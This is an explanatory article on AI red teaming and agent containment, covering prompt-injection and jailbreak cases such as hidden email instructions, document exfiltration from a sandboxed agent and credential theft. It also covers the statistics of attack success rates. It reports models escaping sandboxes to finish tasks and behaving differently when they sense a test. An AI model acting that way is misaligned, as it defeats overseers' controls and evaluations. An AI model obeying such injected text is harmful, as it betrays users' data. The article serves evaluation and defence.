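# Published adversarial tests as evidence that AI systems are contained, and whether different developers' results can be compared

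## What is being tested, and what developers publish

Adversarial evaluation, which most people in the AI industry call red teaming, means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. The companies that train AI models (called developers, or vendors where they sell access) attack their own systems before a release and publish part of what they find. Buyers, regulators and researchers read the results as evidence that a system keeps within its limits. The official US definition is broad. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the national standards institute (NIST), covers any organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developer's help.

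The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and US planners kept the colour for the Soviet Union in their Cold War simulations. By the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams probing classified computer systems, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, proposed extending the practice to AI. In August 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted.

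The term "red-teaming" now covers both simulated attacks and simpler tests of AI models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out after the DEF CON contest that a cybersecurity red team tries to break into a building or a network as a real attacker would, whereas the contestants mostly typed prompts. A developer that reports having "red-teamed" a model may have spent an afternoon asking it awkward questions or a month trying to break out of its own infrastructure. CSET warned that describing a model as red-teamed does not by itself make it safe and secure.

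### The attacks and the defences

An agent is a model with tools that let it open web pages, run code or send email as well as write text. Everything it reads comes in through one channel, and the user's request and an attacker's text reach the model as the same kind of tokens (the units of text a model processes), according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, to make it act for the attacker. In an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one email in the inbox contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every message that contains the word "confidential".

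The user is the victim in that example, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. One of the DEF CON challenges was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number. The two problems share some techniques, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

An agent's surface is where it encounters outside material, such as a browser, a code repository or a connected mailbox. A browser is a particularly wide surface because every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry an injection, and a misled agent can click, fill in forms and download files.

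Developers defend agents by training the model to ignore injected instructions and by adding safeguards around it, such as a classifier that flags hidden commands in a web page before the agent acts. They also run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for a coding agent, which can change files only in its project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file on the disk could give itself network access.

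Developers also use sandboxes to run tests. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an artificial web that the company built for Chrome's browsing agent. The agent requests a well-known site at its real address and receives a synthetic copy, and none of its traffic reaches the internet. Google tried to make the web realistic because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

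After an attack, a judge decides whether it worked. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. In the email example, a rule could be enough, such as checking whether a confidential message arrived at the attacker's address. For a jailbreak, the judge has to decide whether an answer was really harmful. Developers often use a second model for this, and it also makes mistakes.

### Two claims in one word

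"Contained" can mean that the agent cannot leave its environment, or that nobody will turn the model against the person it works for. Developers' engineers tend to use the word in the first sense, while customers probably take it to mean both.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from 2026, distinguishes controls on the environment, which set a hard limit on what an agent can reach, from training and classifiers, which only shape what the agent tends to do, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. The post also describes a case in which the first kind of protection held and the second failed. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. An outsider showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent send the user's documents to an attacker through a destination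 the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It has since closed that route.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues explain in *KAIROS* (2026) that isolation limits where an agent's effects can reach, but not what the agent does with the access it already has. This is a problem for browser agents. An ordinary browser keeps websites apart, so that a page on one cannot read a user's data on another, but an agent signed in as the user can carry data and actions between them. In the tests in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), the browser kept the sites separate, but text planted on one page still led agents to approve access on a second site when the user had only asked them to read something.

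The opposite also happens, and the boundary fails while the model is still working for its user. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (October 2026) reports that a firm called Forever Security examined the browsers inside five AI coding assistants. In all five, a web page or local file could reach the computer behind the browser, and in three of them a single file could read the rest of the disk. The fault in those three was in the browser's own rules, so training the model to resist injection would not have fixed it. The boundary can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic writes that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

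One incident from the same post fits neither pattern neatly. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told Claude to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, who did not know the prompt contained it, so defences guided by the user's wishes provided no grounds for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack.

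### Finding a failure, measuring a rate

Forever Security needed only one working attack on each product. It did not have to report how many ideas it had tried first or how often the attack would succeed for someone else, because one example refutes the claim that a page cannot read the disk. This older use of red teaming needs no statistics, and it is worthwhile if the vendor repairs the fault. But it cannot show that a system is secure, because a team that finds nothing may have tested a strong system or may have looked in the wrong place.

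The other use is to measure how often attacks succeed. A tester makes *n* attacks, a judge marks *k* of them as successful, and the attack success rate is *k*/*n*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weaknesses and that testers increasingly use it to produce attack success rates. They describe the rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a threat model, which has to specify three things: the exact criteria for success, the attacker's possible goals and the weight given to each, and the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints.

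An attack's success rate depends on the test conditions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers, that carried an injection against ChatGPT. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user gave a broad instruction to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear on a new employee. This result does not show how often the attack would work with a narrower request or a different email.

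Results also depend on whether the attacks adapt. Static attacks are fixed in advance, like a file of 500 hostile emails written last year. Adaptive attacks change in response to what the system does. For example, an attacker who sees the agent ignore one wording tries another. A developer can report results from either kind as an "attack success rate".

The two uses conflict. A team looking for failures sensibly tries the attacks most likely to work and skips the rest, so its success rate depends on its choice of attacks as much as on the product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions for anyone planning such an exercise, and they are equally useful to readers of the results: what exactly was tested, which threat model the testers had in mind, which specific weakness they were looking for, and how they decided that they had succeeded.

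### The documents

Evidence about containment is spread over several kinds of publication.

| Document | Who writes it | What is in it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (or model card) | The developer, when it releases a model | Its own attack tests, its safeguards, often a summary of outsiders' tests | Corporate customers, journalists, researchers |
| Safety framework report | The developer, under its own policy on dangerous capabilities | Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and what protections follow | Regulators, policy researchers |
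| Incident report | The developer, the organisation that suffered the harm, or an investigator | What failed in practice and what the failure reached | Security staff, regulators, the press |
| Outside evaluator's report | A government institute or independent testing group | Tests that the evaluator chose or ran | Regulators, developers, researchers |
| Public competition result | The organisers, sometimes with developers as partners | Attacks by many people under common rules | Researchers, developers |
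| Benchmark paper | Academic or company researchers | A set of tasks and attacks for others to reuse | Researchers, developers' test teams |

One document can cover several of the six kinds in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three, at least in summary. Its contents list includes jailbreak tests, prompt injection tests, evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research (an independent testing organisation), and results under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The part on prompt injection begins on page 15 and the next chapter on page 17, in a document of more than 70 pages. System cards can also change after release, so it helps to note the date when quoting a number from one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes a change log.

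Few people read these documents from end to end. Even the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who comes close, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks just as one would expect, and that he does his best to skip it. His discussion of Anthropic's newest card, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, better shows why the cards are worth reading. He compares Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds with a report from METR, an outside evaluator, that had appeared a few days earlier, and he finds the judgement hard to defend. He could make this comparison only because there was a report that Anthropic had not written.

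### A buyer asks

Suppose an insurance company wants a browser agent for its claims department. The agent will read staff mailboxes, open the websites of garages and builders, and fill in forms. The head of procurement asks the vendor to show that the agent is contained.

The vendor sends the system card. Its prompt injection results bear on half of the request, namely whether a hostile page or email can turn the agent against the clerk using it. The buyer should check which configuration the vendor tested. Anthropic published results for its Chrome extension with the model alone, with older safeguards and with newer ones, and the gaps were large. Results for the bare model, or for safeguards she isn't getting, don't describe the product she is buying. The card's jailbreak results address a separate but reasonable concern, whether her own staff can misuse the tool.

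The safety framework report is the least useful document for judging whether a system is contained. It covers questions such as whether the model could assist a serious cyberattack, and a regulator would start with it. It is still somewhat relevant to containment because, as Anthropic observes, more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction.

The procurement head also asked whether a page can get through the browser to the laptop underneath, and an injection rate doesn't measure that. For this she needs the vendor's account of its sandbox and any findings from outside security researchers. These sources may disagree about what counts as a failure. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever Security's reports, saying that their products ask the user whether to trust a project folder before work begins. Forever's researcher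 replied that the tools are unusable without that consent, so everybody gives it. Both sides accept that the file could read the disk but disagree about the threat model, so the procurement head has to decide whose threat model better fits her claims department.

She can learn what has gone wrong in practice from incident reports, several of which have appeared in 2026. For evidence from outside the company, she can turn to evaluators, competitions and benchmark papers. For example, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) uses automated attacks to test whether browser agents will carry data from one site to another, which is close to what she fears. Such a paper covers only the versions tested, and a vendor may have changed the model since.

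No vendor can tell a customer how much harm a misled agent could do in her office, because that depends on which accounts the agent can open and what it may do without asking. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to give an agent only the data a task requires, to keep it logged out when it doesn't need to sign in, and to give it specific instructions rather than broad ones. Asking a clerk to confirm each action is weaker protection than it sounds, since Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests.

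Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers proof that no web page will ever mislead its agent. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and Anthropic writes that no browser agent is immune to it.

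## What a test with no successful attack proves

Suppose the browser agent's vendor tells the procurement head that its testers made 520 attacks and none worked. The measured attack success rate was 0%. The product's true rate is almost certainly higher, but 520 failed attacks limit how high it can plausibly be, and we can calculate that limit with a few lines of algebra.

### The upper bound

Let *p* be the probability that one attack succeeds. Assume that *p* is the same for every attack and that the outcome of one attack has no effect on the others. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of a clean result, in which all *n* attacks in a test fail, is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

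If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, the chance that all 520 fail is 0.99^520, or about 0.5%. A product with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass this test 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 95% of the time.

To get a bound, find the rate at which a clean result would become surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

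*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is the exact 95% upper bound. For *n* = 520 it comes to 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. This is a weaker statement than "there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%", which would also depend on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, or 0.58% for 520 trials. Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 5% is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets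 the researcher choose another level. At 99% confidence, the bound for 0 in 520 rises to 0.88%.

The same equation gives the number of trials a test needs. Ruling out a rate of 1% requires enough trials to bring 0.99^*n* down to 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.1, so 299 trials without a successful attack are enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995, and each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many.

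The bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10% even for a product that never fails. The rule of three draws the same criticism in the drug-safety literature, because it can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The ceiling is still useful to the insurance company. If attackers aimed 1,000 similar injections at its agent in a year, a clean result in 520 trials would be consistent with five or six of the injections getting through.

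### Weighing a clean result

A buyer may also want to know whether a clean result is good evidence that a system is one of the safer ones. Kaur (2026) addresses this by comparing two hypotheses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. Under the first, risk is elevated and attacks succeed at rate *p*. Under the second, risk is acceptable and attacks succeed at a lower rate, *rp*. Kaur mostly uses *r* = 0.5 because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports.

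The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

A reader multiplies the odds of elevated risk by Λ, so a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the failure rate is 0.1% under elevated risk and 0.05% otherwise, 520 trials with no successful attack give a Λ of 0.77. A reader who started with the two hypotheses equally likely would then put the chance of elevated risk at about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%. The same test result is therefore much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

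Anyone who wants Λ to fall to some threshold τ can calculate the necessary number of trials in advance:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)], or roughly −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)] when *p* is small

The threshold can come from the costs of a mistake. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should want the odds of elevated risk to fall by a factor of 100. Here are some of the sample sizes that Kaur calculates, with *r* = 0.5:

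| What a clean result would support | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

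AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is enough for the first three rows at a rate of 1% but for none of them at 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

The formula also gives a rate below which testing stops being useful. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Within that limit, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of elevated risk unless the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, however varied the prompts are. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is rarer than this, and notes that the rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are contested and mostly unmeasured. For any danger that is rarer, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

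This boundary is less firm than Kaur's word "impossibility" suggests. The limit of 100,000 assumes a certain budget, and a tester with ten times that budget could detect rates ten times lower. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers will find more failures, which can make a rare category detectable again.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single success. With 520 trials, an elevated rate of 0.1% and a lower rate of 0.05%, one success multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. Measured by the absolute value of the factor's base-2 logarithm, the success provides 0.625 bits of evidence and the clean result 0.375. The two are equally strong when the elevated rate is about ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *n* is the number of trials and *r* is the lower rate divided by the elevated rate (0.5 here). For 520 trials, that is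 0.13%. Below that rate the single success is stronger evidence, by a factor of more than 260 at one in 100,000. Above it the clean result is stronger, by a factor of 1.4 at 1%.

Kaur offers the last figure to correct critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The arithmetic is right but easy to misread. A system that fails 1% of the time should produce about five successes in 520 attacks, so a single success is also evidence that the system is safer than that. A clean result is only somewhat stronger evidence. According to the preprint, one success favours the safer hypothesis whenever the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing rate, which here means above about 0.27%. So the clean result outweighs a success that points the other way only when the elevated rate is in the narrow band between 0.13% and 0.27%.

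None of this applies to whether a system can fail in a given way at all. One reproduced failure almost settles that, while trials with no failures provide little evidence about it, because a system that fails very rarely will pass them nearly as often as one that never fails.

Kaur concedes that the mathematics is elementary, a special case of a bound that the medical statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, since few developers publish any. Their exact values don't affect the broad conclusion that present benchmarks are adequate at a harm rate of 1% and inadequate at one in ten thousand. But to use the table, a reader has to decide which column applies, and often nobody knows.

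### What counts as one trial

All these calculations depend on *n*, which is easy to inflate. Suppose an expert sends an agent a hundred prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the reply to the last. Kaur counts this whole campaign as one trial because the later prompts depend on the earlier ones. A second trial must start from scratch with a different operator or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. A hundred independent failures give an upper bound of 3%, while one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns. Five failed campaigns lower it only to 45%.

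Security researchers had this argument long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, companies offered prizes to anyone who could break their encryption or firewalls, then advertised the unclaimed prize as proof of security. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. The sponsor usually cannot tell, and often does not know whether the contestants were competent.

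Fixed sets of prompts have a milder form of the problem, because the prompts are often written from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt from a template will probably resist the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. The result is the effective sample size.

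With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rule of thumb and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly for a published figure.

The failure rate also depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a response, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur's example comes from Anthropic's card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Testers used 328 prompts, and for four of them the model gave a response that the judge considered more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Customers would want the rate per response, since they receive responses. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640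 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts produced at least one, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured failure rate can depend on the number of answers sampled per request. The researchers gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak added. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A tester who tried each request only once would have concluded that either model handled nearly all of them safely.

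### Whether the test could have caught a bad system

A clean result is also no evidence of containment if the attacks would have failed against any system. For example, 500 hostile emails written to fool a different company's agent might fail against the vendor's agent even with all its defences switched off, in which case the clean result was certain from the start. Testers can check this by running the same attacks on a system they know to be vulnerable, which experimenters call a positive control.

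Kaur builds this into the likelihood ratio by replacing the two failure rates with two properties of the test. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the test succeeds against a risky system, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A clean result over *n* independent runs then has the ratio [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. The preprint illustrates the formula with invented numbers:

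- A campaign of attacks that beats 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones is very informative. One failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to match it.
- A campaign that beats 90% of risky systems and 85% of acceptable ones is a poor test. Five failures of this campaign are worth less than one failure of the better campaign.
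- A campaign that beats 90% of both carries no information. The ratio is exactly 1, and when the campaign fails the reader learns only that the attackers had a bad day.

The second and third cases matter because skilled red teams like to advertise how often they break in. If a team breaks into nearly every system it attacks, its rare failure to break in is weak evidence that a system is well defended, unless the team beats well-defended systems much less often than weak ones. But a test that clearly separates well-defended systems from weak ones needs very few runs, so Kaur's pessimism about rare failures applies mainly to large sets of fixed prompts and much less to skilled attackers.

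Both probabilities are hard to measure. To measure *q*₁, a developer needs a model that has the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The tester will also overrate the test if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. To measure *q*₀, somebody first has to decide which model counts as acceptable.

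Medicine has a less formal version of the same check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Schneier's essay describes a contest that failed to expose an insecure cipher. In the mid-1980s the designers of the cipher, called FEAL, published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other methods, and Schneier writes that everyone agrees it was badly flawed. In hindsight, FEAL was a positive control for this kind of contest, meaning a flawed system that a reliable test should have exposed.

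Schneier gives several reasons why contests miss such flaws. Organisers often keep the design secret and define a win narrowly, while professional codebreakers assume that the attacker knows everything except the key and count any weakness as a result. The prizes are also small for the work involved. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks of one expert's time, and the expert may win nothing. Schneier compares a contest to offering $10,000 to the first person who steals a book from his house. If nobody does, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or one got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

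Schneier judges a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it has survived, citing ciphers that experts had studied for years or decades. That standard works poorly for AI agents because developers replace their models every few months. His conditions for a fair contest are more useful. The organisers must specify the system completely and must not restrict what counts as a break.

### Inputs outside the test

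The upper bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Suppose an agent has a flaw that appears only when a web page is in Portuguese, and the testers used one Portuguese page in 10,000. The test will probably miss the flaw, while a customer in Lisbon could see failures every day. Running more trials with the same mix of pages would hardly help, because so few of them would be in Portuguese.

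Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had typed into chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because the real questions came from ordinary users, and attacks should look different from those. It matters more whether the benchmarks resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

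Small changes of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a separate model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was just under one in a million. For the most effective of the 25 paraphrases, it was 19%. A tester who used only the original wording could have run it a hundred thousand times and probably seen no harmful answer. An attacker can keep rewording the request until a version works, then reuse that version.

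### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Recording each attack only as a success or a failure loses information about how likely the model is to comply. A prompt that fails once counts as a failure, whether the model would comply with it once in a hundred tries or never. Several research groups have tried to recover this information, and their methods are the best available response to the claim that no feasible test can provide information about very rare failures.

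*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimates the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, even when none has appeared. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as extreme floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line and extend it to a larger number of prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

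A factor of ten is crude, but far more informative than a count of zero. Across the misuse experiments, the method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time. It assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the paper considers only attackers who do not adapt. The researchers checked their forecasts on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but popular models receive billions of queries a day.

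Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They adjust the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered model, and give less weight to answers that the alteration made more likely. An answer that became 1,000 times as likely counts for a thousandth. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while plain sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy.

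Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by training the altered model specifically to produce the rare event. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. A tester would need about three billion clean trials to rule out a rate that low by counting. On GPT-2 Small, after training the altered model, they needed only 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than one in ten million, and 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But both models they tested, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards, and they chose events whose true probabilities they could verify independently.

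Kaur writes that the boundary would move if someone found a method for which the amount of testing needed grew more slowly than one divided by the failure rate. Importance sampling appears to do this for one source of failure, the random variation in a model's responses to a fixed prompt. It requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it but the insurance company could not. The vendor might be able to use it to tell the procurement head how often its agent would obey one particular hostile email, but the rate for emails that attackers have yet to write would still be unknown.

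## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a second vendor bids for the insurance company's contract and reports an attack success rate of 4%, while none of the first vendor's 520 attacks succeeded. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a product with a true rate of 4% would almost never block 520 attacks in a row. But the first vendor tried each attack once, while the second vendor's testers tried each attack goal 100 times and counted a success if any try worked. A rate of 4% per goal over 100 tries means that between 0.04% and 4% of the individual tries succeeded. The first vendor's result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.57%, so the second product could be the safer one.

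In a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, argue that many published comparisons have flaws like this one. They draw a parallel with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment is better is about future patients. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not support that claim, however many patients took part.

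An attack success rate estimates a probability, which the threat model defines. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the underlying probabilities would give good evidence about which system is safer. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its own probability well. A larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either condition, because it only reduces random error.

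Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee that their scores can be compared. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, the new score doesn't mean what the old one did. Some comparisons also require different test materials. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, a tester needs separate materials for each language and a common definition of toxic speech.

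### The number of tries

The main example in the paper is a jailbreak that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an older attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But their method sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, so it had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one.

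If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, this comes to 98%. A method that works once in a hundred tries could therefore score far above 0.31 through repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, giving GCG 392 tries too by using the strings it produced along the way.

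They then tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature (the setting for how random the answers are). The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 0.83 of the requests. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries each, and the best of them scored 0.88 on the same model, though with a different judge. These figures are useful as examples of how measurement fails, but they come from old models and aren't evidence about the security of current products.

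The 0.83 may be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to the same model 100 times each, at a lower temperature. Huang and colleagues' classifier, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, found at least one success for 80% of the requests. A newer model with stricter scoring instructions found at least one for 50%, and an informal review by hand put the figure at about 42%. Some of the answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Repetition clearly works as an attack, but its measured success rate depends on the judge.

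The number of tries can also change which of two products looks safer. Imagine one product that always fails on 5% of goals and never on the rest, and another that has a 1% chance of failing on each try at any goal. Their attack success rates are 5% and 1% with one try per goal, but 5% and 63% with 100 tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that randomly altered letters did worse than a trained attack model on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

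This makes it risky to convert a rate from one number of tries to another. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a company that makes red-teaming software, offers the approximation *p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*K*) and warns that it assumes identical, independent tries. For the first imaginary product, the formula turns 5% over 100 tries into 0.05% per try, although the true rate per try is 5%.

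Feng and colleagues have a better method, which estimates how much the goals vary in difficulty. If a test has made *n* tries at each goal, the predicted rate after *N* tries is

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α comes from the pattern of successes across goals and sets how fast the share of unbroken goals shrinks. Using 100 tries per goal to predict the rate after 1,000, they were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying the simple formula to each goal separately gave an average error of 12.0 points. A buyer could use this method to put two vendors' results on the same number of tries if both published their counts for each goal. It would not work for adaptive attacks, because it assumes independent tries.

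*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated tries are informative only if the responses differ. If the model gives the same answer every time, 100 tries amount to one, so the paper recommends checking how many responses are distinct. Some researchers also count an attack as successful only if it works on repeated runs, rather than on any one try. *The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that raising the requirement from one run to ten can sharply lower the rate for the same attack.

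### Errors by the judge

Two rates can share a definition and still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

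Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Half the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly, but one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Promptfoo gives error rates that reproduce these scores. The judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer that reports only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in error rates.

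False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If no attack succeeds and the judge wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes, the developer will report a rate of about 2%. Two developers who report rates of 1% and 2% may have measured only their judges' mistakes. The problem is smaller when a simple rule can decide whether an attack succeeded, as in the earlier email example.

Changing the judge has reversed published rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, they were 64% and 36%. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, under a judge that only looked for common refusal phrases. Under a stricter judge,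 it was 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

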